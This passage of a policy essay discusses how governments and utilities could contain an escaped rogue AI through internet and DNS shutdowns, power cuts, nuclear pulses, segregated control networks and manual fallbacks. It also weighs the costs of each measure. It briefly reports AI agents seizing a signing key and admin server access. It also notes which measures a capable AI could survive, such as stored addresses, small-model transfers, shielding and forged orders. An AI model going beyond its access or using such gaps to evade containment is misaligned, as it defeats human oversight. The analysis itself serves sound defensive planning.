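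Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that no government can turn off, but the argument is good. OpenAI's agents carried out a similar but smaller attack in July, when they obtained the package server's signing key. If each of five signers had an independent 5% chance of losing its key, the chance of a thief getting at least three would be about 0.12%. The risk would be higher if the signers used the same software, since a flaw that exposed one key could expose them all.

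## What would cutting networks or electricity achieve, and at what cost?

Many governments have already cut off a country's internet, and any of them could cut off a region's electricity, but none can yet refuse a licence to an AI chip. Cutting networks or electricity needs no new hardware and can affect machines that nobody has listed. It also affects everyone else in the area, so it only makes sense when responders can't find the AI's copies and deal with them individually.

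Gruetzemacher ranks the things an AI needs roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would do. Data centres would do the least, followed by networks, robots, factories and power. Vermeer examines two measures that might work worldwide, an internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space.

### Could anyone shut down the whole internet?

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, by Vermeer's count, that pass traffic to one another. Nobody is in charge of all of them. Vermeer considers attacking the system that routes traffic, the domain name system, and the physical links.

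Internet routing depends on each network announcing to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and on the neighbours passing this on. A small group of very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, connects most of the other networks. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

The US government would need control of almost all these companies at the same time, but most of them are probably based abroad and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. The plan also works only if the AI can't build fast enough connections through smaller networks, which Vermeer thinks may be an unrealistic assumption if the AI is highly capable. The government might be able to withdraw the routes of American providers alone, but that would mostly isolate the United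 States.

Domain names are an easier target. The domain name system (DNS) translates names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each "server" is a group of machines, and the 13 groups total nearly 2,000 machines, so an operator would have to shut down all of its machines.

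Even then, little would happen at first, because other servers store the answers to earlier lookups. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Some network administrators keep their own copy of the root file, so their lookups could keep working for longer.

An AI with a list of numeric addresses wouldn't need DNS lookups. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", and a smaller failure in May 2026 illustrates his point. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a review of outages by the internet company Cloudflare, describes how the registry for Germany's .de domain replaced a security key and began issuing invalid signatures. Servers around the world that check those signatures then rejected every request for a .de site. Pages wouldn't load and emails bounced, although the websites' own computers were still running. A program that had stored their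 addresses could have kept contacting many of them, but very few people could have.

Vermeer's argument is weaker for an AI that pays for the resources it uses. An AI that rents servers, for example, needs its cloud provider and its bank to keep working, and both use domain names. Losing DNS would probably harm that AI more than one running on hacked machines.

The physical links are the hardest to cut. Networks meet at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. The attempt would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic would still flow through satellites and private links between large companies.

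Disrupting most traffic would take far fewer sites. Undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents, and a few exchanges in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London carry a disproportionate share of international backbone traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably be enough. Small islands are particularly exposed. In June 2026, a single fibre cut near Saint Lucia reduced the country's traffic by about 60% for most of a day, according to Ohlsen.

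A partial network cut would make it much harder for a large AI to copy itself but would barely affect its ability to send messages. Suppose a copy still has a satellite link that carries one megabit per second. Sending the one terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 93 days, while sending a page of instructions would take a small fraction of a second. The cut could therefore stop the model from spreading between continents, but copies already in place could keep working together. A smaller model, with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, could still be sent in about 30 hours.

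### Contained, and harder to remove

Vermeer stresses that cutting routes would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and the same is true of disabling domain names or cutting cables. Somebody would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

Cutting networks would seriously hamper the clean-up. The police clean-ups of PlugX and Emotet both relied on infected computers being online. Software companies also deliver most patches over the internet, so disconnected machines would stay open to whatever flaw the AI had used. Responders might have to travel to each site with a clean copy of the software on a drive.

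Cutting the internet would also disrupt much that people rely on. Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that now depend on it. A company whose phones run over the internet couldn't call its staff to explain what had happened. It is quite possible that a worldwide cut would disrupt the response more than it would disrupt the AI, especially if the AI had prepared for the cut and the responders hadn't.

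Cutting the internet could still be justified if an AI is rapidly spreading copies of itself. It would gain time, but only for as long as society could cope without the internet. Vermeer suggests that the shutdown could follow an attack by a hunter AI, which would need a network to reach its targets.

### Cutting off one country

National shutdowns are much easier, and governments order them often. Cloudflare reports that in January 2026 Uganda's communications regulator told mobile operators to cut internet access before an election. Sudan's government shut down the internet ten times between April 13 and 23, for about three and a half hours each time, to stop pupils cheating in exams.

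In the classic case of a government cutting off a country's internet, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect late on January 27, 2011, during mass protests. They withdrew most of the country's internet routes within about half an hour. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for a few more days. Mobile phone calls also stopped for about a day. Internet service came back on February 2, after roughly five days.

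The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. That is a reasonable minimum, because it covers revenue lost by telecoms and internet companies. It leaves out effects on tourism, online shopping and call centres, as well as the harm to people who couldn't find out whether their relatives were safe.

Iran's shutdown in 2026 lasted far longer. The government cut the internet on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and began restoring access only on May 26. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured the shutdown at 2,093 hours, a little over 87 days, according to Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*. The government had also cut the internet for part of January, during protests.

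While Iran's internet shutdown was still under way, NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown on record, but noted that some countries had had longer regional or intermittent ones (Khaleej Times, *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, disputes the record because Libya was offline for nearly six months in 2011. Iran has about 15 times the population Libya had then, so its shutdown was probably the largest by number of people affected.

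### How Iran did it, and what stayed online

Iran could do this because nearly all its foreign traffic passes through a central gateway, run mainly by one state company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the gateway kept announcing most of the country's addresses but silently discarded the traffic. At the lowest point, scans from abroad detected only about 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, roughly 1% of the usual number. The United States has many more international connections and no equivalent gateway, so it couldn't simply copy the method.

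A separate domestic network kept running behind the gateway, so Iranians could still use local messaging apps and banking, and government and other critical services could work internally. This was an improvement on January, when many local websites were also unreachable, according to the Internet Society. But DW (2026) reports that most Iranians were left with little more than state-controlled networks and state media.

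The government also made exceptions. Officials and state media figures had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and state-backed phone companies later sold a "Pro Internet" service to selected customers. Madory found that this approved traffic grew steadily and soon far exceeded the small amount that had got through in January. Some networks were unaffected by the cut because their traffic went through foreign providers instead of the Iranian gateway.

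A cut like this would do little to an AI with copies inside the country, because they could still communicate and spread over the domestic network. It would be more useful as a quarantine, either to protect a country that the AI hadn't reached or to contain copies that were all in one place. It would also stop agents in Iran that relied on a model running abroad.

The exceptions would weaken a quarantine. Each one would keep a legitimate service running but give the AI another machine through which it might cross the border. A government that let its banks and hospitals stay connected would have to be sure that none of them was infected. Iran's list grew partly for economic and political reasons, and the same could easily happen in an AI emergency.

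### How much did it cost?

Estimates of the cost to Iran differ widely. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL attributes the best-known estimate to Afshin Kolahi, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, who put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million. Iran's communications minister put direct losses at $35.7 million, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026) reports losses of just over $6 million a day but gives no source for the figure.

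Over 88 days, the minister's figure comes to about $3.1 billion, and the lowest one to about $530 million. The larger estimates are harder to total because it is unclear whether they include direct losses. NIAC treats $70 million to $80 million a day as the total including indirect damage, which would mean $6 billion to $7 billion for the shutdown. If direct losses have to be added to that, the total could exceed $10 billion.

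The direct figure of about $35 million a day is the most believable of these. The chamber represents businesses that wanted the internet back, so it had a reason to give a high number, but the minister, whose government had cut it off, gave a similar one. The two figures may not be independent, though, and neither came with a published method. NIAC credits the higher figure to "independent economists", but it matches the one from the chamber's official, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate. The war was also damaging the economy, which makes any indirect loss very hard to isolate.

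None of these figures would transfer well to another country. Iran had spent years building a domestic network, and sanctions had already partly isolated it. The minister's estimate works out to about 39 cents per Iranian per day, so a richer country that runs its payrolls and hospitals on foreign cloud services would lose much more.

The financial cost also excludes much of the harm. The communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million people, about one Iranian in nine, depended on the digital economy. Madory cites the researcher Sara Bazoobandi, who argues that the blackout hid atrocities from the outside world without meaningfully limiting Iran's enemies. A government could also use an emergency power meant for stopping a rogue AI to hide atrocities.

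### Switching a country back on

Connectivity recovered quickly. Ynet reports that it rose from 34% of normal on the afternoon of May 26 to 86% by about 9 p.m. Israeli time, on NetBlocks' measure. Internet use recovered less. Two days after the restoration began, international traffic was only about 60% of its level before January 8, according to data from the network company Kentik cited in Filterwatch (2026). Ohlsen reports that Cloudflare's measurements also settled at about 59% of the level before the shutdown.

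Government policy caused much of the gap. After the January shutdown, the government had let people reach only approved sites, and traffic stayed at 25% of its earlier level, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The government also kept filtering messaging and app stores after May. A network can therefore come back in hours while much of the harm lasts far longer, because customers have gone elsewhere or because the government wants to keep its new controls.

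Iran's shutdowns also show how hard it would be to check whether a cut was working. Monitoring only the announced routes showed almost no change, because the routes stayed in place. Cloudflare (2026) also saw this and suspected filtering. After each restoration, scans seemed to show about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns. Most of these machines didn't exist, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that equipment at the gateway was sending false replies in their place. Responders trying to isolate an AI would need several kinds of measurement, or they might think they had cut off machines that were still connected.

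### Cutting the electricity

An AI can keep computing without a network but not without power. Cutting power to one building also affects only the people inside it and those who use its services. But data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over automatically when the grid fails, so if a power company disconnects the building, somebody also has to turn off the generators.

Cutting power to a whole region would reach machines that nobody had found, including home computers and small server rooms. But homes, traffic lights and trains would lose power immediately, and phone masts would fail when their batteries ran down, typically within hours. Places with generators and plenty of fuel, mainly hospitals and data centres, would keep running the longest.

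The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how quickly this can happen. Spain's prime minister said the country lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60% of what it was using. The grid then collapsed in both countries. Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* (2025) describes the blackout as a clear demonstration of how much the internet relies on a stable grid. In Portugal, internet traffic fell by about half immediately and by about 90% within five hours.

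Portugal's grid was back around midnight, after about 12 hours, and Spain's around 4 a.m., after nearly 16. A data centre with working generators and two days of fuel could have run throughout. The blackout would not have stopped an AI in such a building, only weakened its connections.

Press reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Three members of one family died after breathing fumes from a generator at home. Others died in a fire started by a candle or after their home breathing equipment lost power. Counts like this usually miss deaths with a less obvious connection, such as those of sick people who couldn't call an ambulance.

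Eight people died out of about 60 million, but a longer power cut would probably cause more deaths per day, because the danger grows once hospitals run out of fuel, water pumps stop and medicines get warm. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could affect "life support equipment for billions". Far fewer people than that use such equipment, but billions do rely on electricity for water, food and medical care.

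A government could spare hospitals the worst of a blackout by sending fuel to them but not to data centres. Responders would still have to wait a day or two for the data centres to run out of fuel, and the AI might use that time to move.

A regional cut also leaves copies of the AI running elsewhere. Suppose the region holds 40% of the copies and the rest double every three days. The remaining copies would reach the original total in about 2.2 days, only a few hours after a data centre in the region with two days of backup fuel ran out.

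### Starting a dead grid

Power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so most of them can't restart a dead grid. Engineers begin with the few that can start unaided, often hydroelectric plants, or bring in power from neighbouring countries, as Spain did from France and Morocco. They use that power to start larger stations, then reconnect customers in small groups. Supply and demand have to stay closely matched throughout, or the restored section can go down again.

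A planned power cut should be easier to reverse than an accidental blackout, because operators could shut stations down in an orderly way and keep some ready to restart. But if several neighbouring countries cut their power together to stop an AI, none could help the others restart. Control rooms also need to communicate with power stations during a restart, so cutting the networks at the same time would slow it down.

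To keep rogue copies from restarting when the power returns, grid operators could restore everyone else but leave the data centres disconnected until inspectors had examined them. They couldn't do this for every home computer. If responders know which data centres to leave off, they could have cut power to only those from the start. A regional blackout therefore helps further only by shutting down machines they don't know about.

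Responders also cannot assume that a machine has stopped because it no longer sends network traffic. Ohlsen finds that a power failure in Tanzania in June 2026 looked almost the same in traffic data as the government's shutdown of the internet there in October 2025. An AI could still be running on a computer that has generator power but no network connection, and traffic data would not distinguish that computer from one without power.

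### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and can damage electronics. Vermeer treats this as a last resort. The pulse might reach computers that nobody could find.

A single explosion produces a pulse of over 75% of the maximum strength across only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, but it is not known how far apart.

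Even that many might not stop the AI. At full strength the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would get about 50 volts. Large data centres may have similar shielding, and much modern electronics has some protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without trying it.

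Long wires pick up more energy from an electromagnetic pulse than short ones do, so power lines are among the most exposed equipment. A pulse could cripple the grid that hospitals depend on while doing little to the chips in a shielded data centre. The AI would lose grid power too, but it might have generators, or backups to recover from. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it.

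Other nuclear powers would see American warheads detonate above their territory. Unless Washington had convinced them of its purpose, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might fire back. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, which seems right. If responders know which buildings to target, cutting the power to those buildings would shut down the computers inside with far less damage.

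Broken equipment also takes much longer to restore than equipment that was switched off. Drone strikes hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates around the start of March 2026, and on April 30 AWS said the region still couldn't reliably support customers' applications. After a pulse, many countries might need the same spare parts at once.

### Comparing the blunt options

Gruetzemacher doesn't think disrupting an AI requires a complete internet shutdown, although he expects a partial one to let it keep spreading. He also doubts that responders will often need to close just two or three data centres. He argues that an AI that has got out of one building is likely to be in many places, so the next step up from closing one data centre may be a very large shutdown.

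He also considers restoring power but leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected indefinitely. This would avoid many of the deaths from a long blackout, and could keep the AI contained without anyone having to find it. But people would be very tempted to reconnect if the AI stayed quiet. Within three months, Iran's government faced growing public pressure to restore access, even though a domestic network was still running.

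| Option | Reach | Effect on the AI | Effect on society | Reversibility | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw internet routes worldwide | Most of the internet, if nearly all Tier 1 providers take part | Hinders copying and coordination, but not computing | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | Probably hours to days | All running copies |
| Shut down the root name servers | Worldwide, after about a day | Small if it has stored numeric addresses | Most websites, email and apps fail | Probably hours | All running copies |
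| Disconnect major exchanges and cables | Most traffic, but not all | Slows large transfers much more than messages | Little or no service between some regions | Days if unplugged, much longer if destroyed | All running copies and some slow links |
| Cut one country's internet at its border | One country, apart from exceptions | Blocks most crossings, but copies inside can still work together | About $36 million a day in direct losses in Iran, by the minister's estimate | Hours technically, longer in practice | Copies on both sides of the border |
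| Cut power to one site, including generators | One building | Stops every copy there | Loss of the services in that building | A day or more | Stored weights, and copies elsewhere |
| Cut power to a region | Homes at once, data centres when their fuel runs out | Stops copies without backup power first | Deaths within hours, and growing danger to hospitals and water supplies | 12 to 16 hours in Iberia, perhaps much longer without neighbours' help | Stored copies that may restart with the power, and copies elsewhere |
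| Nuclear pulse | About 100,000 square kilometres per explosion at high strength | Unknown, and possibly small in shielded data centres | Lasting damage to power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Damaged equipment needs repair or replacement | Shielded machines and backups |

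## Could infrastructure be built so that an AI can be cut off without the rest?

Cutting off a region's internet or power does so much damage because an AI there uses the same cables as everyone else. A water company can't change that for the whole region, but it can arrange its own equipment in advance so that it can cut off an AI while disconnecting less of everything else.

### Places to cut

Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, did not trust that it could isolate its business computers from the equipment that runs the pipeline. In May 2021, criminals infected those computers with ransomware. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline equipment, but the company had already shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days. A company that suspected a rogue agent in its office network could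 easily do the same.

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that controls pumps, valves and turbines. Australia's cyber security agency and agencies in other countries wrote a guide to isolating it (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guide distinguishes physical separation, where OT shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect OT and keep operating. A utility has to separate its OT before it can isolate it, because it can't disconnect the office network from the pumps if both run through the same switch.

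Many organisations divide their networks in software instead. A virtual local area network, or VLAN, makes one physical switch behave like several. This is cheap, but anyone who takes over the switch can remove the division. The guide calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure. That judgement seems right for a rogue AI too, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared server in July.

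| Feature | Failure it prevents | Cost in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | An agent in one department can reach all the others | Staff have to set up and maintain every permitted connection |
| Separate network for industrial controls | Cutting off an agent in the office also stops the pumps | Duplicate switches, servers and cables |
| Physical disconnect operated by a person | The AI controls the software that would cut the connection | Someone has to be close by at all hours |
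| Revocable identity for each agent | Revoking a shared login also stops innocent programs | More accounts to manage, and work stops if a login expires too early |
| One-way data link | Commands enter through a link meant only for sending readings out | Nobody can adjust equipment through it |
| Offline backup | The AI alters the backups along with the originals | Staff have to make and test copies, which are always slightly out of date |
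| Manual operation | The service stops when the automation does | Training, extra staff and less efficient running |

Agent identities are probably the easiest of these to improve. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, warns that agents commonly hold logins that cover many services and never expire, and that nothing automatically revokes them when an agent behaves strangely. To cut off such an agent, someone has to track down each login. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents.

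One-way links usually use a data diode. It can have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make data travel backwards. But most software is designed to receive replies to what it sends, and the Australian guide warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt the equipment by dropping these replies.

Separate cables aren't enough if the control network still depends on services from the office network. The guide lists login servers, clocks, shared storage and backup services as common examples. If the pumps' control system checks passwords on an office server, disconnecting the office network locks the operators out. Recovery plans can have the same problem. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises operators to look for procedures that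 need a software licensing server, which may be unreachable in a crisis.

### A water utility before and after

Suppose a water utility serves 30 districts, each with its own pumping station and a tank that holds eight hours' supply. An AI agent schedules the pumps to run when electricity is cheap. The office computers, the agent and the pump controls share one network, and the agent sends its schedule straight to the pumps, which stop if they lose contact.

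One night the agent starts logging in to machines it has no reason to use. The engineers can revoke its login, but they don't know what else it has accessed, so they shut down the whole network. That stops billing and email, which can wait, but it also cuts the control room off from every pumping station, and crews have to drive out and start the pumps by hand. Only three crews are on call, and each needs an hour per station. They reach 24 stations in the first eight hours, and the other six districts run out of water.

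Now suppose the utility had given the pumps their own network, with its own switches, login server and clock. Tank readings leave through a data diode, and the agent uses them to plan a pumping schedule on a separate computer. Each day an operator checks the schedule and types it in. Every pump also has a simple local controller that starts it when the tank falls to 40% and stops it at 95%, regardless of the schedule.

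When the agent misbehaves, the engineers unplug its computer. If they aren't sure that is enough, they unplug the office too. The pumps continue on the approved schedule and then switch to a standard one. Nobody loses water, though running without the agent might add $800 to a daily electricity bill of $10,000.

In normal use, the utility has to pay for the duplicate equipment and perhaps half an hour of an operator's time each day, or about 180 hours a year. I would expect managers to abolish the typing, because it is tedious, the schedules are nearly always fine, and connecting the agent directly would save those hours. But a direct connection would also give the agent a way back into the pumps. Even with the typing, a bored operator might approve a harmful schedule, so the local controllers are needed as well. None of these measures work if the agent has already reached the pumps' network,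 for instance through an engineer's laptop.

The utility needn't disconnect everything at once. The Australian guide gives an example of a graduated plan for a fictitious electricity company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut every connection between the control systems and other networks in the company.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
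5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

An AI agent in the office would lose its route to the pumps by the third step, but the utility would keep its links to neighbouring suppliers. The guide advises companies to decide in advance what would trigger each step and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

### Has anyone operated like this?

In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, they were still operating some breakers manually, according to Kim Zetter's 2016 account in *Wired*. Zetter also reported that many American grid operators had no manual backup, so they might have taken longer to restore power.

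After a ransomware attack in March 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which had about 35,000 employees, disconnected its networks and switched plants to manual operation. Its smelters kept running almost normally, but the division that makes shaped aluminium parts lost a lot of production. The attack cost the company roughly $70 million.

Whole countries have also practised isolation, though with power grids rather than computers. In February 2025, after years of preparation, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian grid and ran their power systems on their own for about a day before joining the grid of continental Europe.

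These cases are good evidence that essential services can keep running without their usual connections, but weaker evidence about a plant designed around AI. The Ukrainian workers had breakers they could close by hand and knew how to do it. A newer plant may not have manual breakers or workers who know how to use them.

Governments now want operators to plan for much longer periods. CI Fortify, a programme run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asks them to prepare for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also asks them to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, and work out what service those customers need. TechInformed's *CISA Tells Critical Infrastructure Operators to Plan for Isolation* explains that operators should assume they may have no reliable phones, internet or outside suppliers. SecurityWeek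 notes that the goal is to avoid a complete shutdown.

Practice matters more than the written plan. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends routine tests of manual controls, backups and standby systems. The Australian guide adds that operators should periodically isolate all their vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss a dependency they share. It also warns that companies will compete for the same fuel, contractors and incident responders in a crisis. A test at one utility under normal conditions won't reveal those shortages.

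Long isolation has its own risks. Disconnected machines miss security updates, and outside experts can't see what is happening on them. Staff also have to carry files in on USB drives, which can bring in worms such as PlugX.

WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) passed the guide on to water utilities in July. It is unknown how many of them could follow it today. The guide reports no results from real utilities and was written with human hackers in mind. Gruetzemacher considers it "unacceptable" to design protections only against human attackers, since an AI adversary may find routes that people wouldn't.

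### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher argues that this kind of preparation can reduce the danger from a rogue AI by keeping recovery possible, however capable the AI becomes, and by reducing the harm that containment causes.

To keep recovery possible, he wants people to retain controls that an AI can't override through software. Every large power station would have a physical shutdown that people operate, and restarting the station would require two people to prove their identities in person. Robots would stop unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, much like the expiring chip licence. He admits these examples need much more technical detail. Experts would also have to keep updating a list of every condition that recovery depends on, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage that.

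Reducing the harm of containment resembles ordinary disaster planning. Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, medicines and backup power. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their work.

He claims that separate networks and fallbacks would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. The rule for pausing a suspicious evaluation applies here too. Suppose a shutdown would prevent a rogue AI from doing $100 billion of damage. If the shutdown costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile only if the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real. If separate networks and fallbacks reduce the cost to $1 billion, a 1% chance is enough, so leaders can act on much earlier evidence.

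I find this persuasive, although leaders who can act on weaker evidence will also act on more false alarms. If they order ten times as many mistaken shutdowns and each does a tenth of the harm, the total harm from mistakes stays the same, but they have a better chance of stopping a real threat in time. Gruetzemacher limits the claim to an AI that is deliberately resisting control, because automatic circuit breakers for accidents don't need a leader's approval.

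He also wants those circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anything compromises them. This is sensible for the link between an agent and the pumps, but it would be a bad rule for the pumps themselves, since an attacker could then stop the water just by damaging the breaker. Separating the two makes the rule much safer, because the breaker can then disconnect the agent and nothing else.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from trying to take control. This is more speculative because it assumes that the AI would weigh its chances of success. He acknowledges that an AI that expects to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

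### Limits on even a superintelligent AI

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater argued that these measures could still be useful against a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. They reasoned that such an AI would still be subject to the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and that security engineers could build on those limits. The aim is to make an attack take more time and resources, and to improve the chance that somebody notices it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

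In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. The more capable they assume AIvan to be, the more protections the defenders add. The defenders take the encryption keys offline, shield the equipment to stop it leaking radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, which the sender uses once. Take a message of a single bit, where 0 means "stop" and 1 means "run". Alice and Bob share a secret random bit *k*, and Alice sends *c* = *m* + *k*, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If AIvan sees *c* = 1, the message could be 1 with a key of 0, or 0 with a key of 1. Both keys were equally likely, so seeing *c* doesn't change the probability of either message:

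*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*)

No amount of intelligence can extract the message from *c*, because *c* by itself contains no information about it.

This proof shows that the pad keeps the message secret, but the pad doesn't protect against tampering. If AIvan controls the line, it can change *c* from 1 to 0 without knowing the key, and Bob will then decode "run" as "stop" or "stop" as "run". Engineers know how to add a check for tampering, but someone has to remember to add it, because the proof covers only the failure the designer was thinking about.

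AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the related argument that some important things about the future are unknowable to any AI. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they dominate, and physics makes some of them impossible to remove by measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that there is still "ample headroom" above humans, and imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people thinking at 100 times human speed. Both points are correct, but the reply matters more for defence, because a rogue AI only has to find a weakness before the defenders do, not predict everything.

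### People, flaws and time

A common objection is that an AI would persuade somebody to plug the cable back in rather than attack the mathematics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the AI. They add that defenders can require several people to approve an action or give each of them only part of a secret.

An AI is less likely to get into any one site if it must persuade several guards who decide independently. If it has a 30% chance of persuading each of three guards, its chance of persuading all three is 2.7%. But if one forged order would fool all three, the chance stays near 30%. An AI can also try many sites. If it tried 1,000 utilities with three independent guards each, it would get into about 27 on average. It would also fail at about 973, and people at many of those would presumably raise the alarm, so the outcome depends on how quickly one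 utility's warning reaches the rest.

Designs have flaws too. Stuxnet, a worm written by human programmers, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before it was discovered in 2010. It reached machines that weren't connected to the internet, probably on USB drives. In a July 2026 working draft, the security engineer ekr (2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, and that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Layered defenses are a reasonable answer, because an AI then has to exploit several flaws instead of one. They help much less if the layers share a supplier or a maintenance laptop.

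The objection about time is harder to answer. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If specialists separated 20 a week, they would need 48 years to finish. Most Americans get their water from the largest tenth of these systems, and separating only those would take about five years. That is more realistic, but it covers only one industry in one country and leaves out the small systems that can least afford to do the work themselves. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe their idea as a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test, so it won't speed up the work soon.

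Some sites may never be able to disconnect fully. The Australian guide says a service spread over a wide area may have to use a telephone company's lines, and recommends encrypting the traffic and preparing to rebuild the control systems quickly. Encryption prevents an AI from reading or forging commands on those lines, but the lines will still stop working if responders shut down the telephone company's network.

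### Would the money be better spent on prevention?

It is usually much cheaper to stop an AI at its developer, as OpenAI could have done in June, than to protect everything it might attack. If separating one water utility costs $200,000, separating 50,000 of them costs $10 billion, not counting hospitals or power grids. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the same money would pay for much better monitoring and safety research there. Even Gruetzemacher, who wants more spending on resilience, says that developers are probably the only ones who can stop a resisting AI before the damage spreads, unless governments impose major regulation.

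Resilience may also make people complacent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States more resilient without restricting the pace of AI progress. People who think that pace is the main danger could reasonably worry that governments will treat separate networks as permission not to slow down. If those networks then fail against a much more capable AI, the country will lose control despite having paid for them.

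Relying on prevention means it has to work at every developer, including those that publish their models' weights, and Jackson doubts that it can. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee how separate failures will interact. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure spreads before anybody understands it. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. Segmentation directly reduces the coupling, so it can limit how far a failure spreads, whatever caused it.

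*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND crisis exercise named more resilient infrastructure as one of three priorities for preparing before a crisis, along with rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats and a detailed response plan. A government can fund an AI company's monitoring within a budget year, but rewiring a power grid takes too long to begin after an AI has escaped. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare to contain an AI rapidly, and that they and outside researchers prioritize safety and alignment.

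Putting a water utility's pumps on a separate control network also protects them from ransomware gangs and hostile states, which already attack utilities. Separate control networks, offline backups and practice at manual operation are therefore worth paying for even if no AI ever escapes. If a rogue AI were the only threat, I would put most of the money into prevention. Measures useful only against a superintelligent AI, such as coded authorisations for every robot, compete directly with prevention for funding, and for now they look like the weaker investment.

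## When would a damaging shutdown be justified, and who could order it?

Separate networks and fallbacks make a shutdown less harmful, but someone still has to decide whether to order one. That person probably won't know for certain whether the AI is out of control, how much damage it would do, or whether the shutdown would stop it.

### Weighing the harm

OpenAI's rule for pausing a suspicious evaluation makes sense because a pause is cheap and usually works. A wider shutdown may leave copies running, so it averts only part of the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *D* the harm it would do if nobody acted, *e* the share of that harm the shutdown would avert, and *C* the harm the shutdown itself would do. On average, the shutdown does more good than harm when

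*p* × *e* × *D* > *C*

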